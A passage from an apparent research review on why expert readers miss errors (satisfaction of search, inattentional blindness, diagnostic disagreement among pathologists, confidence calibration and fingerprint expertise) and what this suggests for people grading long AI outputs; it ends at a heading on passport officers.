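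They also gave up sooner after finding an obvious face. They searched for an average of 16.5 seconds when they missed a lone camouflaged face, but only 12.8 seconds when they found the obvious face and missed the camouflaged one, not counting the time they took to report the obvious face. People who habitually kept searching after a first find caught more of the camouflaged faces (a correlation of 0.54) and were less affected by the presence of an obvious one (−0.32).

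The researchers also checked whether the effect was a statistical artefact. Suppose we count only the scenes in which someone found the obvious face first, or found nothing else. That leaves out the scenes in which the camouflaged face was so easy for that person that they spotted it first, and makes detection look worse than it is. Even if finding one face had no effect on finding the other, we should expect a detection rate of

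P × F ÷ (P × F + 1 − P)

where P is the detection rate for a camouflaged face on its own, and F is how often people who found both faces found the obvious one first. With P at 58.3% and F at about 88%, the expected rate is roughly 55%. The actual rate was 46.2%. So about a quarter of the apparent 12-point drop came from the way of counting, and the rest was real. The choice of method can matter a good deal: the 2021 review compares four ways of calculating the effect from a single set of data, and the standardised effect size ranges from 0.93 to 1.63.

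This is the best evidence so far for early stopping, but it is partly correlational. Nobody made participants search for longer to see whether the effect went away, and a correlation of −0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the differences between people. Stopping early was also fairly sensible in this task. Each participant saw 36 scenes with an obvious face and 24 without, and 12 scenes in each group had a camouflaged face. The chance of a camouflaged face was therefore one in three when there was an obvious one and one in two when there wasn't. As with rare abnormalities, people may search less because they expect to find less. Adamo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who expected a second target searched for longer.

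Another explanation, called perceptual set, is that finding one thing prepares readers to find more of the same and makes them worse at noticing anything different. Much of the evidence for it comes from a simulated baggage-screening task with close to 100 kinds of target. People missed fewer second targets when these resembled the first in colour or category, and fewest when the two were identical. But they still missed some identical targets, so perceptual set cannot explain every miss.

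Evidence from radiology is more limited. In a study of patients with several injuries, radiologists were less prone to satisfaction of search when both fractures were minor than when one was major. They may have been looking for more fractures of the same severity, or the major fracture may have taken up more of their attention.

That second interpretation comes from the resource-depletion theory, which holds that people keep a found target in mind, leaving less attention and working memory for finding another. Cain and Mitroff tested this by removing the first target from the screen as soon as participants found it, and participants then missed fewer second targets. Early stopping does not obviously explain this, because removing the target should not make people less satisfied with having found it. In a related experiment, the search ended once people had found one target, and the same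 display reappeared shortly afterward without that target. People then found the remaining target as often as they would have found it alone. Early stopping can explain this result more easily, though, because the second showing also let people start a new search.

Other findings also fit the theory. Clutter around a target made it harder to find when it was the second target, but not when it was the only one. People were more likely to miss a second target if their eyes reached it within about 200 to 500 milliseconds of landing on the first. But Adamo and colleagues criticise the theory for not explaining why a target keeps using attention after it has been found. They propose that the found target becomes the template for the rest of the search, which would explain both why it keeps using attention and why people favour similar targets.

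Eye tracking suggests that the cause varies with the task. In one study of chest X-rays that Wu and Wolfe describe, very few of the second-target misses were search errors, while 35% were recognition errors and 58% were decision errors. The radiologists had looked at most of the abnormalities they missed, so stopping the search early is a poor explanation for those misses. In a laboratory search for the letter T among Ls, however, search errors were the largest group, at 37.8%. Early stopping is therefore a plausible cause of some misses, particularly in long or difficult searches.

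The remedies researchers have tried have mostly had discouraging results. An early trial of a checklist, which should help if readers are stopping their search too soon, found no benefit. *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities* (2016) notes that the radiologists in that trial had to turn away from the image to use the list, so it was not an ideal test.

Computer prompts for one kind of abnormality did not help radiologists find other kinds either. In *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, Berbaum and Caldwell gave radiologists prompts that always marked the nodule and never gave a false alarm. The radiologists were about as prone to satisfaction of search as in earlier experiments without prompts, and if anything their thresholds for reporting other abnormalities were higher. Describing the search aloud did reduce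 second misses in the study mentioned above, possibly because it made radiologists more deliberate.

### Whether experience protects against a second miss

*Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers* (Adamo, Roque and colleagues, 2023) compared 34 people with experience of breast imaging, about half of them radiologists in training, with 42 undergraduates who had none. Both groups searched computer-generated mammograms for up to two lesions, which could be masses or calcifications (small calcium deposits). Each image with two lesions had matching versions with only one of them. Participants found 52.2% of the lesions that appeared alone, but only 29.6% of the same lesions when they had already found another. The drop was almost the same in both groups.

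| Experiment | Participants | Detected without another target | Detected with another target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adamo and colleagues, virtual mammograms | 34 experienced readers and 42 novices | 52.2% | 29.6% |
| Hollingworth and colleagues, hidden faces | 60 novices | 58.3% | 48.1% |
| Hollingworth and colleagues, hidden faces | 18 radiologists | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Berbaum and colleagues, chest X-rays | 20 radiologists | 34.6% | 29.0% |

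This task is a poor test of whether radiologists' training protects them, so the result doesn't show that expertise is useless. The experienced readers were no better than the undergraduates at finding single lesions either, and both groups clicked on healthy tissue in more than half of the images. Every mass had the same shape and size, as did every calcification, so the undergraduates could learn exactly what to look for from a few practice images.

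Experience did make some difference. The undergraduates found 36.7% of second lesions that were the same type as the first but only 18.9% of those that were a different type, much as perceptual set would predict. The experienced readers found 29.4% and 29.8%, respectively. They know that masses and calcifications can occur together, so they may have switched more readily between looking for each. They were also faster, searching images with one lesion in 15.9 seconds, while the undergraduates took 25.8.

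Hollingworth and colleagues also gave their forest scenes to 18 radiologists at a conference, nine of them still in training. These radiologists spent longer on each scene than the untrained participants had and found more faces, but an obvious face still reduced their detection of camouflaged ones by 18.5 percentage points. The sample was small, and radiologists don't look for faces among trees in their work. At most, the result suggests that reading medical images does not teach a general habit of continuing to search after finding one target.

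### Missing what one is not looking for

A reader can also overlook something obvious without having found anything else, because they are not searching for it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, about half of the people who counted passes in a ball game failed to notice a person in a gorilla costume walking through it. Drew, Võ and Wolfe later inserted a picture of a gorilla, about the size of a matchbook, into a chest CT scan and asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules. Twenty of them (83%) did not notice the gorilla.

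Most of the radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked straight at it. Wu and Wolfe report that these radiologists spent nearly six seconds on the slices that showed it, and that their eyes rested on it for about a third of a second on average. Most of these misses were recognition errors under the dwell-time rule. The radiologists did better than untrained people who performed the same task, but the experiment is limited as a guide to medical practice because radiologists have no reason to watch for a gorilla in a lung scan.

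Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021), in *The invisible breast cancer*, therefore used a finding that radiologists are supposed to report. They asked 50 radiologists to mark every lung nodule of at least 3 millimetres in a series of chest CT scans. The last scan also showed enlarged lymph nodes and a breast mass 9.1 centimetres across, about 30 times the size of the smallest nodule. The researchers then asked whether the scan had shown either abnormality. Thirty-three radiologists (66%) said it had shown no breast cancer, and 15 (30%) said it had shown no enlarged lymph nodes.

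The radiologists who missed the mass had as many years of experience as those who saw it, and had found about as many nodules. Specialists in chest imaging did no better than the others. Experience may still help modestly, since these comparisons involve only 50 people and the evidence on whether reading more scans each week helped was inconclusive, but a large benefit seems unlikely.

The researchers then showed the same scan to 30 other radiologists and asked them to tick the abnormalities it contained on a list that included nodules, a breast mass, enlarged lymph nodes and pneumonia. Only one of the 30 (3%) missed the mass, and three (10%) missed the lymph nodes. The mass was therefore easy for radiologists to see when they were looking for it.

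However, the two groups differed in more than the breadth of their search. The second group read two scans, did not have to click on each nodule, and saw the words "a breast mass" on the screen. The first group answered from memory after the scan. The fall from 66% to 3% therefore reflects all these differences together, and the radiologists might not have done as well if asked to report anything abnormal without a list.

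An experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe suggests that people might miss things even when they know to look for them. Untrained volunteers searched for three specific pictures and, at the same time, for anything belonging to three broad categories, such as animals, hats or fruit. They found the specific pictures easily but missed more than 30% of the items from the categories.

### What might carry over to long model answers

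All of these experiments used images, so applying them to written work is an inference. If satisfaction of search works the same way in text, a grader who notices a misspelled company name in a long financial memo will be less likely to notice a discount rate ten paragraphs later that makes the valuation wrong.

If one error is enough to reject the memo, the grader can stop after finding it without harm. Missing the other errors is dangerous when the grader deducts points for each error or lists errors for someone to correct, because the memo might lose a point for spelling and still go to the client with the wrong valuation. Hollingworth and colleagues note that radiologists face the same danger when the first finding is a false alarm and the one they miss is malignant.

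The three explanations differ on which errors a grader would miss. Early stopping would mostly cause a grader to miss errors near the end of an answer. Perceptual set would lead a grader who has caught one invented citation to check the remaining citations and overlook an arithmetic error. Depleted attention would make a grader most likely to miss errors just after the first one, while still working out what is wrong with it. The image experiments cannot show which of these is most common in text, where people mostly read in order and can easily go back.

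The division into three kinds of miss also needs adapting. Someone who reads a short answer from start to finish looks at every sentence, so misses from never looking should be less common than on a CT scan. They could be very common in a large change to a computer program if the grader opens only some of the files. Omissions do not fit the scheme, because a missing warning has no location in the text for the reader to look at.

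Inattentional blindness has a fairly direct counterpart in grading with rubrics. An instruction to mark every nodule of at least 3 millimetres is a narrow rubric, and two-thirds of the radiologists who followed it missed a large tumour. A grader checking a legal brief against a list of required points might likewise overlook an invented precedent that the list doesn't cover. The tick-list in the second experiment by Williams and colleagues worked far better, but it named what the radiologists had to find, and people who write rubrics can name only the errors they expect. Adding a line such as "any other serious error" might not be enough to solve this, judging by the volunteers who kept missing hats and fruit.

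Researchers could test the main inference with Berbaum's original design. They would plant the same subtle error in two copies of an answer, add an obvious error to one copy, give the copies to different graders, and count only how often each group reported the subtle error. They would also need pairs of answers without the subtle error, to tell whether the obvious error had made graders worse at spotting a second error or, as with the radiologists in 2015, only more reluctant to report one.

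## How accuracy and confidence change as cases get harder

Most of the misses described so far involved things that readers recognise easily once they look for them, such as the large breast mass on a chest scan. Other abnormalities are hard to judge even when someone looks straight at them. Some of the best evidence on these comes from pathologists, who diagnose disease from slides of tissue, because researchers can give the same slide to dozens of them and see how much they agree.

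### Agreement with an expert panel

For *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (2015), Elmore, Longton and colleagues asked 115 pathologists from eight US states to read 60 breast biopsies each, from a pool of 240. The pathologists saw one slide per case and had no time limit. Three internationally known breast pathologists set the reference standard by reading all 240 cases separately and then meeting to resolve their disagreements.

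Each case fell into one of four categories: benign, atypia (abnormal-looking cells that raise the risk of later cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ, or DCIS (cancer cells still confined to the milk ducts), and invasive cancer. The pathologists agreed with the panel on 75% of readings overall, but on fewer than half of those for atypia.

| Panel's final diagnosis | Pathologists agreed | Gave a milder diagnosis | Gave a more serious diagnosis | Panel members' own agreement before conferring |
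|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 87% | – | 13% | 91% |
| Atypia | 48% | 35% | 17% | 80% |
| DCIS | 84% | 13% | 3% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 4% | – | 97% |

If the panel was right, a milder diagnosis is a miss and a more serious one is a false alarm. Pathologists missed atypia about twice as often as they exaggerated it. The disagreements were spread widely across pathologists and slides, so a few weak pathologists or odd slides did not account for the result.

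Agreement was lower still for moles and melanomas. In *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017) had 187 pathologists read 48 skin biopsies each and sorted their diagnoses into five classes. Agreement with a panel of three specialists was 92% for class I (ordinary moles), 25% for class II (moderately abnormal moles), 40% for class III (which includes melanoma still confined to the top layer of skin), 43% for class IV (thin invasive melanomas) and 72% for class V (thicker invasive melanomas). On average, the pathologists used ten different diagnostic terms for the same slide, although many of these terms lead to the same treatment.

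Both studies deliberately included far more borderline cases than a pathologist normally sees. After adjusting for this, Elmore and colleagues estimated that a panel would confirm 83% of skin diagnoses in ordinary practice. The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides* gives a figure of 92% for breast biopsies. But a panel would confirm only about 38% of atypia diagnoses and would give a milder diagnosis in 54% of these cases. Benign biopsies are so common that the small share pathologists mistake for atypia outnumbers the real cases. Similarly, most of a grader's flags can be false when errors are rare.

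The breast study angered many pathologists. *A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration* (Halasey) is a round table of three critics. One of them, David Dabbs of Magee-Women's Hospital in Pittsburgh, objected that pathologists normally have several slides, can order further tests and are expected to consult colleagues about difficult cases. He also said that they often prefer to diagnose atypia rather than DCIS from a small sample, because a surgeon will then remove the whole lesion and they can examine it properly. That preference might explain why pathologists in the study called 7% of the DCIS cases atypia, but not why they called 35% of the atypia cases benign, since a benign diagnosis would normally lead to less follow-up.

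The study probably overstates how often hospitals give patients a wrong diagnosis, as its critics say. Its comparison between easy and hard cases is more reliable because the same restrictions applied to both. However, extra slides and a colleague's opinion would presumably have helped most with atypia.

### Whether the panel is right

A more basic objection is that the experts on the panels also disagree. The three breast specialists gave the same diagnosis for only 75% of the cases before they conferred. Their 80% agreement with the final diagnosis of atypia also makes them look more accurate than it should, because they decided that diagnosis themselves. Elmore and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict patients' outcomes any better than those of the other pathologists.

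Adding more experts does not remove the problem. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025), eight expert pathologists examined 792 suspicious skin lesions from eight German hospitals. At least five of the eight agreed on 91% of the lesions, and all eight agreed on 54%. But they were unanimous on only 10 of the 73 lesions that the panel finally labelled as non-invasive melanoma, and a third of the thinnest invasive melanomas had no majority diagnosis.

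When there was no majority, the most experienced member decided. This pathologist diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than the others did, and chose it for 37 of the 72 undecided lesions. One person's judgement therefore determined nearly a fifth of the dataset's 199 invasive melanoma labels. The researchers released the dataset partly to help develop AI diagnostic tools, and a tool trained on it would learn this pathologist's threshold for some of the hardest cases.

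A panel's diagnoses of atypia are hard to check against later outcomes. Eric Walk of Roche Diagnostics, another of the critics in Halasey, cites a Mayo Clinic study of 698 women with atypia, of whom 20% developed invasive cancer over an average of more than 12 years. Most women correctly diagnosed with atypia therefore stayed free of invasive cancer throughout the study. Outcomes could show whether women diagnosed with atypia by a panel fare worse as a group than those diagnosed with it by ordinary pathologists, but they can't settle whether a particular slide showed atypia.

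Even a good outcome can fail to show which pathologist's diagnosis was right. *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* used ten biopsies on which a local group of pathologists had failed to agree. In every case, the tissue that doctors later removed was benign and the next annual mammogram was normal. But the original biopsy could have contained atypia and removed all of it.

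Elmore and colleagues sent 118 of the skin pathologists the same slides again at least eight months later, without telling them. The pathologists put 67% of the slides in the same class as before, but only 35% of those they had first put in class II. This suggests that they didn't disagree with the panel only because they held firmly to different standards, since they should then have classed each slide the same way both times.

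Some of the error must be real, whatever the panel decided. If every slide has one correct class, then when two pathologists classify a slide differently, at least one of them is wrong. In the skin study, two pathologists differed 45% of the time, so at least 22% of their readings were wrong. Measured against the panel, 48% were wrong, so the panel may have made the error rate look up to about twice as high as it is.

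Elmore and colleagues also replaced the panel's answers with the most common diagnosis among the participants, and then with the most common one among those with specialist qualifications. Disagreement stayed above 40% in each of the three middle classes. This suggests that the high disagreement wasn't due only to the views of the three experts on the panel, but a majority of pathologists could still share the same mistake.

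The weak point in this reply is the assumption that every slide has one correct class. CLP's *study examines diagnostic accuracy pathologists interpreting breast biopsies* quotes an editorial noting that breast disease is a continuum, which doctors have to divide into categories because they must choose a treatment. Two pathologists could see the same cells and disagree only about which category the cells belong in. Graders could disagree in the same way when using a rubric to label an error in a legal brief "major" or "minor". Low agreement with an expert panel on such a question would not show that a grader had overlooked anything. Referees who judge AI-written proofs may face the same problem when deciding whether a gap is serious.

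### A model of skill and difficulty

A simple model helps to explain when expertise should make the most difference:

P(detect) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a × (skill − difficulty)))

Skill and difficulty are on the same scale. A person whose skill equals an error's difficulty has a 50% chance of detecting it, and the chance rises with skill. The constant a sets how sharply it rises. With a = 1 this is the Rasch model, which researchers in educational testing use to estimate student ability and question difficulty together.

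Suppose an expert has a skill of 2 and a novice has a skill of 0, with a = 1.

| Difficulty of the error | Expert detects | Novice detects | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (easy) | 98% | 88% | 10 points |
| 1 (middling) | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 5 (very hard) | 5% | 1% | 4 points |

The difference in detection rates is greatest at a difficulty of 1, halfway between the two people's skill levels. Both people find most easy errors and almost none of the very hard ones. Which errors count as middling therefore depends on who is being compared. An error that a doctor and a medical student both miss might be of middling difficulty when the same doctor is compared with a specialist.

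Companies may still have reason to use experts for easy errors, even though the expert's advantage per error is smaller on those than on middling ones. If a batch of outputs contains 1,000 easy errors and 20 middling ones, the expert will catch about 100 more of the easy errors than the novice, but only about nine more of the middling ones.

The breast study partly supports the model. If we treat the panel members as experts and the 115 pathologists as less expert readers, the gap between the two groups was 1 percentage point for invasive cancer, 4 for benign tissue, 13 for DCIS and 32 for atypia. As the model predicts, expertise made little difference where almost everyone did well. The gap was widest for atypia, the hardest category, but atypia was not very hard for the panel members, who reached 80% before conferring.

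With *a* fixed at 1, the model also makes a stricter prediction, that the expert's odds of being right should exceed the novice's by the same factor at every level of difficulty (about 7.4 in the example above). This prediction fails in the breast study, where the factor was roughly 1.4 for invasive cancer, 1.5 for benign tissue, 4.4 for atypia and 6.7 for DCIS. The figure for invasive cancer is very uncertain because the panel members made only two mistakes in that category.

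The low figure for benign tissue probably reflects a difference in threshold. The 115 pathologists diagnosed benign tissue 2,658 times, compared with 2,070 if they had matched the panel's answers. Anyone who leans towards "benign" will score well on benign slides and badly on atypia. The model can't account for this because it has a parameter for skill but none for threshold. A grader who flagged every output would therefore get an extremely high skill score, since they would detect every error.

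Neither study by Elmore's group had a category in which nearly everyone failed, so it is harder to test whether experts lose their advantage on very hard cases. *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology* (Helm, Baroz and colleagues, 2026) provides limited evidence that they do. In that study, 24 qualified dermatologists, 31 dermatologists in training and 14 medical students looked at 50 photographs of skin conditions and chose from three possible diagnoses for each. The qualified dermatologists were right 80% of the time when they answered fastest but only 50% when they answered slowest. The trainees were right 57% of the time on their own slowest answers. The qualified dermatologists therefore had no advantage over the trainees when each group answered slowest, although the groups were small and a slow answer does not always mean a hard image.

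Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, fitted a version of the model to 17 small language models that graded students' short science answers. In a set of answers about electricity and electronics, OpenChat-3.5 correctly graded 67% of the second-hardest fifth, while Llama-3.1-8B correctly graded close to none. OpenChat-3.5 correctly graded only 13% of the hardest fifth, so the gap between the two narrowed, as the model predicts. But the researchers estimated each answer's difficulty from the same graders' mistakes, so accuracy was bound to be low on the answers they classed as hardest. The experiment included no human graders.

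### Confidence on hard cases

A grader who cannot judge an output can still pass it to someone else, but only if the grader notices the difficulty. In a 2013 experiment discussed in *Bold and Wrong*, an article from the malpractice insurer CRICO, Meyer and colleagues tested whether doctors notice when a case is difficult. They gave 118 general internists (doctors who treat a broad range of adult illness) written descriptions of four patients, two easier to diagnose and two harder. The doctors received the information in four stages, from the patient's history to the results of the decisive tests. At each stage, they listed up to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

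The doctors correctly diagnosed 55% of the easier cases and 6% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. If we read those scores as 72% and 64%, they were overconfident by about 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones. When they were more confident, they asked for fewer additional tests. They requested more reference materials for the harder cases, but CRICO reports that they generally did not seek more tests or consultations.

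The test included only two harder cases, so an unusual feature of either could have misled most of the doctors. Rating one's confidence at 6.4 out of 10 is also not quite the same as claiming to be right 64% of the time. But neither limitation explains why the doctors' confidence hardly changed when their accuracy fell by nearly 50 percentage points.

Pathologists' confidence follows their accuracy somewhat better. In the breast study, they agreed with the panel on 79% of the readings they felt confident about and 60% of the others. The study's confidence scale ran from 1 for "very confident" to 6 for "not confident at all", so the row labelled "low" in its results is the confident group.

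The pathologists were also fairly good at estimating their overall performance. In *Identifying and processing the gap between perceived and actual agreement*, Carney, Allison and colleagues asked 92 of them how often they thought they had agreed with the panel. Their average estimate was 81.4%, and the true figure was 75.9%. They overestimated most on atypia, where they had done worst. More than half could not say beforehand whether they tended to give diagnoses that were too serious or too mild.

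In the German melanoma study by Haggenmüller and colleagues, the dermatologists who first examined the patients knew that some of their diagnoses were doubtful. The expert panel disagreed with 71% of the diagnoses they made with the lowest confidence on a five-point scale, and with 18% of those they made with the highest. But the dermatologists rarely used the lowest ratings, so only 16% of all disagreements involved diagnoses in the bottom two levels of confidence, while a third involved the top two.

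Confidence can also rise for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, Aiyer, Higham and Yeung reviewed 77 studies, most of which used written cases. In one, extra patient information made clinicians more confident even though it was useless for the diagnosis. In another, a misleading patient history led both novices and experienced clinicians to the wrong diagnosis, yet they remained fairly confident. A long AI-written answer full of plausible background might have the same effect on a grader, though these studies did not test that.

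### Whether experts are better at knowing when they are wrong

Deciding which items to pass on takes more than calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. A grader who is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence on every item is perfectly calibrated, but those ratings don't show which of the grader's answers are wrong. The grader also needs what researchers call resolution, or metacognitive sensitivity, which is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones.

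In *Are Pathologists Self-Aware of Their Diagnostic Accuracy?*, Clayton, Eguchi and colleagues (2023) measured how well confidence separated right diagnoses from wrong ones for the pathologists in both studies by Elmore's group. For each pathologist, they calculated the area under an ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right diagnosis received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The area is 0.5 if confidence does no better than chance and 1 if it separates the diagnoses perfectly.

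The average score was 0.66 for breast biopsies and 0.64 for skin biopsies. Individual scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.87, although some of that spread must be chance, since each pathologist read only 48 or 60 cases. Pathologists with specialist training or more years of practice were no better than the others at recognising their own mistakes, and neither were those who made fewer mistakes.

Helm and colleagues found that how well confidence matched accuracy differed mainly between people with dermatology training and those without it. The medical students were overconfident by 15 percentage points on average, compared with about 6 for both trainees and qualified dermatologists. Resolution, which is how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, was 0.35 for the qualified dermatologists, 0.23 for the trainees and 0.07 for the students, on a scale where 0 means none. When a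 qualified dermatologist gave different confidence ratings to a right and a wrong answer, the right answer had the higher rating about 68% of the time, compared with about 54% for the students, which was not reliably better than chance. The difference between trainees and qualified dermatologists was not statistically significant.

These two studies are compatible. Everyone in Clayton and colleagues' study was a practising pathologist, whereas the students in the dermatology study had no formal training in the subject. People probably need some knowledge of a field to recognise when a case is too hard for them, but there is little sign that further years of practice improve this skill.

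Aiyer and colleagues reviewed 33 studies that measured calibration and concluded that doctors' confidence did not match their accuracy well, whatever their experience. Some studies found that experienced clinicians were better at recognising complex cases and lowering their confidence, while others found no benefit from experience. Some trainees were underconfident. Aiyer and colleagues did not rate the quality of the studies, so the ones that found no benefit may have been weaker.

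Training can apparently improve calibration if it is specific enough. Aiyer and colleagues report that feedback during practice helped, as did telling clinicians to explicitly consider alternative diagnoses, but simply asking them to reflect did not. A company could give graders similar feedback using outputs whose errors it knows, but these would need to include plenty of errors that are hard to spot.

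### When a grader should pass an item on

The breast study shows how well various rules for referring a case to someone else would have worked. The pathologists could not consult anyone during the study, but they recorded how confident they were, how difficult they found each case and whether they would have wanted a second opinion. The figures below are derived from the published results.

| Rule for passing on a case | Share of readings passed on | Agreement with the panel among those readings | Share of all disagreements caught |
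|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologist was not confident | 18% | 60% | 30% |
| Pathologist rated the case as difficult | 30% | 62% | 46% |
| Pathologist wanted a second opinion | 36% | 63% | 53% |
| Pathologist diagnosed atypia | 19% | 74% | 20% |

Passing on only the readings made with low confidence, 18% of the total, would have caught 30% of the disagreements. Passing on the same number at random would have caught about 18%. Passing on the readings for which the pathologist wanted a second opinion would have caught more than either, mainly because pathologists wanted one more often than they reported low confidence. The readings passed on for low confidence and those passed on for a second opinion were about equally likely to be wrong.

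A rule of reviewing only the readings with a diagnosis of atypia would have done no better than picking readings at random, even though atypia was the hardest category. The most common disagreement was a benign diagnosis on a slide that the panel considered atypia, and the rule would miss those cases. It would work better in ordinary practice, where most diagnoses of atypia are too severe. A company that sends an expert only the outputs its graders flagged has the same problem, because the errors the graders missed are among the outputs they approved.

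Rules like these also depend on the person. Clayton and colleagues estimated that for skin pathologists with good self-knowledge (a score of 0.8), the odds of wanting a second opinion were 4.6 times higher when they were wrong than when they were right. For those with a score of 0.5, the odds were about the same either way. Some of this link is expected, because pathologists answered both questions about the same case at the same time. But the link suggests that a company could test whether a grader's doubts are informative before relying on them.

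Applying these findings to people who grade AI outputs is an inference, and we should not expect the exact percentages to hold. The main lesson is that graders should skip items they feel unsure about, but a company should not assume that the remaining grades are correct. Confidence is likely to be least helpful on the hardest items. If graders had to skip any item where their confidence was below 6 out of 10, a grader like the average doctor in Meyer's experiment would still have graded the harder cases and got 94% of them wrong.

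A company could instead use measured error rates to decide in advance which kinds of item need a second reviewer. If graders who check financial memos miss half of the planted errors in tax calculations, every memo with a tax calculation could go to a tax specialist, however confident the first grader feels. A random sample of confident approvals should also get a second review, because nothing else would reveal kinds of error that no one had thought to test for. It is unclear how large a sample is worthwhile. Even in pathology, where doctors cannot get a second opinion on every skin biopsy, the best way to choose cases is unknown, according to *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*.

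Passing an item on helps only if the next person is more likely to catch the error. In the model, moving an error of middling difficulty from the novice to the expert raises the chance of detection from 27% to 73%, but moving a very hard one raises it only from 1% to 5%. For very hard errors, better evidence may help more than another opinion. Diagnoses at one of the German hospitals differed from the expert panel's in 5.7% of cases, compared with 17% to 19% at the others with enough cases to compare. That hospital required a second person to check every melanoma diagnosis, but it also often examined lesions with a special microscope before surgery and routinely stained suspicious samples to show particular proteins. The study can't show which of these measures explains the lower rate. For someone grading code, a thorough set of tests might play the same role as the stain, since it could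 expose a fault that a more senior programmer would also overlook.

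## When experience makes people better at spotting errors

Passing a doubtful item to a more experienced colleague helps only if experience has made that colleague better at spotting errors. Fingerprint examiners are far better than novices at telling similar prints apart, but passport officers are no better than students at matching faces. Radiologists who read more mammograms raise fewer false alarms but seem to miss about as many cancers as those who read fewer.

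### Fingerprint examiners and novices

A computer can search for prints similar to one found at a crime scene, but a human examiner decides whether any of them came from the same finger. Crime-scene prints are often partial or distorted, so two prints from one finger can look different, and prints from two people can look alike.

*Identifying Fingerprint Expertise* (Tangen, Thompson and McCarthy, 2011) tested 37 qualified fingerprint examiners from Australian police forces and 37 undergraduates. Each person judged 36 pairs of prints. Twelve pairs matched, twelve came from different people but looked very similar, and twelve were random pairings. The students wrongly declared a match for 55% of the similar non-matching pairs, and the examiners for 0.7%. The examiners also recognised 92% of the true matches, significantly more than the students, so they were not simply more reluctant to declare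 a match.

These false matches are the closest parallel to a grader's misses, because in both cases a person accepts something wrong that closely resembles something right. (Fingerprint researchers call them false positives, and use "false negative" or "miss" for a true match that an examiner rejects.)

Effort may explain part of the gap, because the students took part for course credit and the examiners had more reason to care about the result. But it is unlikely to explain most of a difference between 55% and 0.7%. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* cites six other studies in which examiners outperformed novices, though most are by members of the same research group.

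*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) describes a larger test without novices, in which 169 examiners had several weeks to judge about 100 pairs of prints each. The examiners made only six false matches in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different people (0.1%), even though the researchers had chosen these pairs by searching the records of 58 million people for similar prints. They wrongly rejected 7.5% of the true matches, and 85% of the examiners made this error at least once.

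The examiners could also answer "inconclusive" or decide that a print was too poor to compare, which makes their error rates look lower. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objects that a study of handwriting examiners kept inconclusive answers in the denominator, in effect counting them as correct. Leaving them out raised that study's rate of false matches only from 3.1% to 3.6%. Leaving them out matters much more for true matches between fingerprints, because examiners left so many of those undecided. The table includes a later version of the test, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), with 156 examiners. Some of its figures are derived from the published results.

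| Share of true matches wrongly rejected, out of | 2011 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| All true matches shown | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Those the examiner thought good enough to compare | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Those on which the examiner reached a firm decision | about 14% | 6.3% |

None of these is the one correct rate, since "inconclusive" may be the best answer for a badly smudged print. The later examiners correctly identified 63% of the true matches they saw, compared with about 32% in the earlier study, perhaps because their prints were clearer. False matches were again very rare, at 0.2%, and one participant made most of them. *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022* describes a similar test with palm prints, in which 226 examiners had a false match rate of 0.7% and wrongly rejected 9.5% of true matches.

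Examiners often don't repeat these errors. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) gave examiners some of the same pairs again. The examiners repeated 30% of their wrong rejections and none of their four false matches.

### What further years add

The examiners in the 2011 study had a median of ten years' experience, but those with longer careers were no more accurate than the rest. Certified examiners reached firm decisions more often than uncertified ones, but the two groups' error rates did not differ significantly.

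Most of the improvement seems to come in the first few years. *Understanding expertise and non-analytic cognition in fingerprint discriminations made by humans* (Thompson, Tangen and Searston, 2014) describes a follow-up experiment that included two groups of trainees. New trainees, who had taken a five-week course or had six months' experience, were no better than novices at telling true matches from lookalikes, but they were more reluctant to declare a match. Trainees with an average of 3.5 years' experience were about as accurate as qualified examiners with an average of 17.5 years.

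This pattern suggests that practice causes the improvement but doesn't prove it, because each group contained different people. The new trainees did no better than the novices, which suggests that police forces don't simply recruit people who are already good at the task. But weaker trainees may leave during the first few years, and only a study that followed the same trainees over time could separate the effect of drop-out from learning.

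An employer could also mistake the new trainees' caution for skill. Anyone who counted only their false matches would conclude that the course had worked. A company that trains graders for a few weeks could make the same mistake if it counts the errors they catch but not the correct answers they reject.

Fingerprint examiners learn a fairly specific skill. In Thompson and Tangen's experiments (*The Nature of Expertise in Fingerprint Matching*, 2014), examiners could still match prints when the researchers added visual noise or showed the prints five seconds apart. But they were no better than novices at recognising prints they had studied a few minutes earlier, and both groups scored close to chance.

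Fingerprint examiners' skill carries over to some closely related tasks. The Psychonomic Society's *When 5 fingers make a person* describes an experiment in which examiners judged whether prints came from the same person, rather than from the same finger. They were more accurate than novices but less confident, with an average confidence rating of about 2.4 on a six-point scale, compared with about 3.1 for novices.

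### Passport officers

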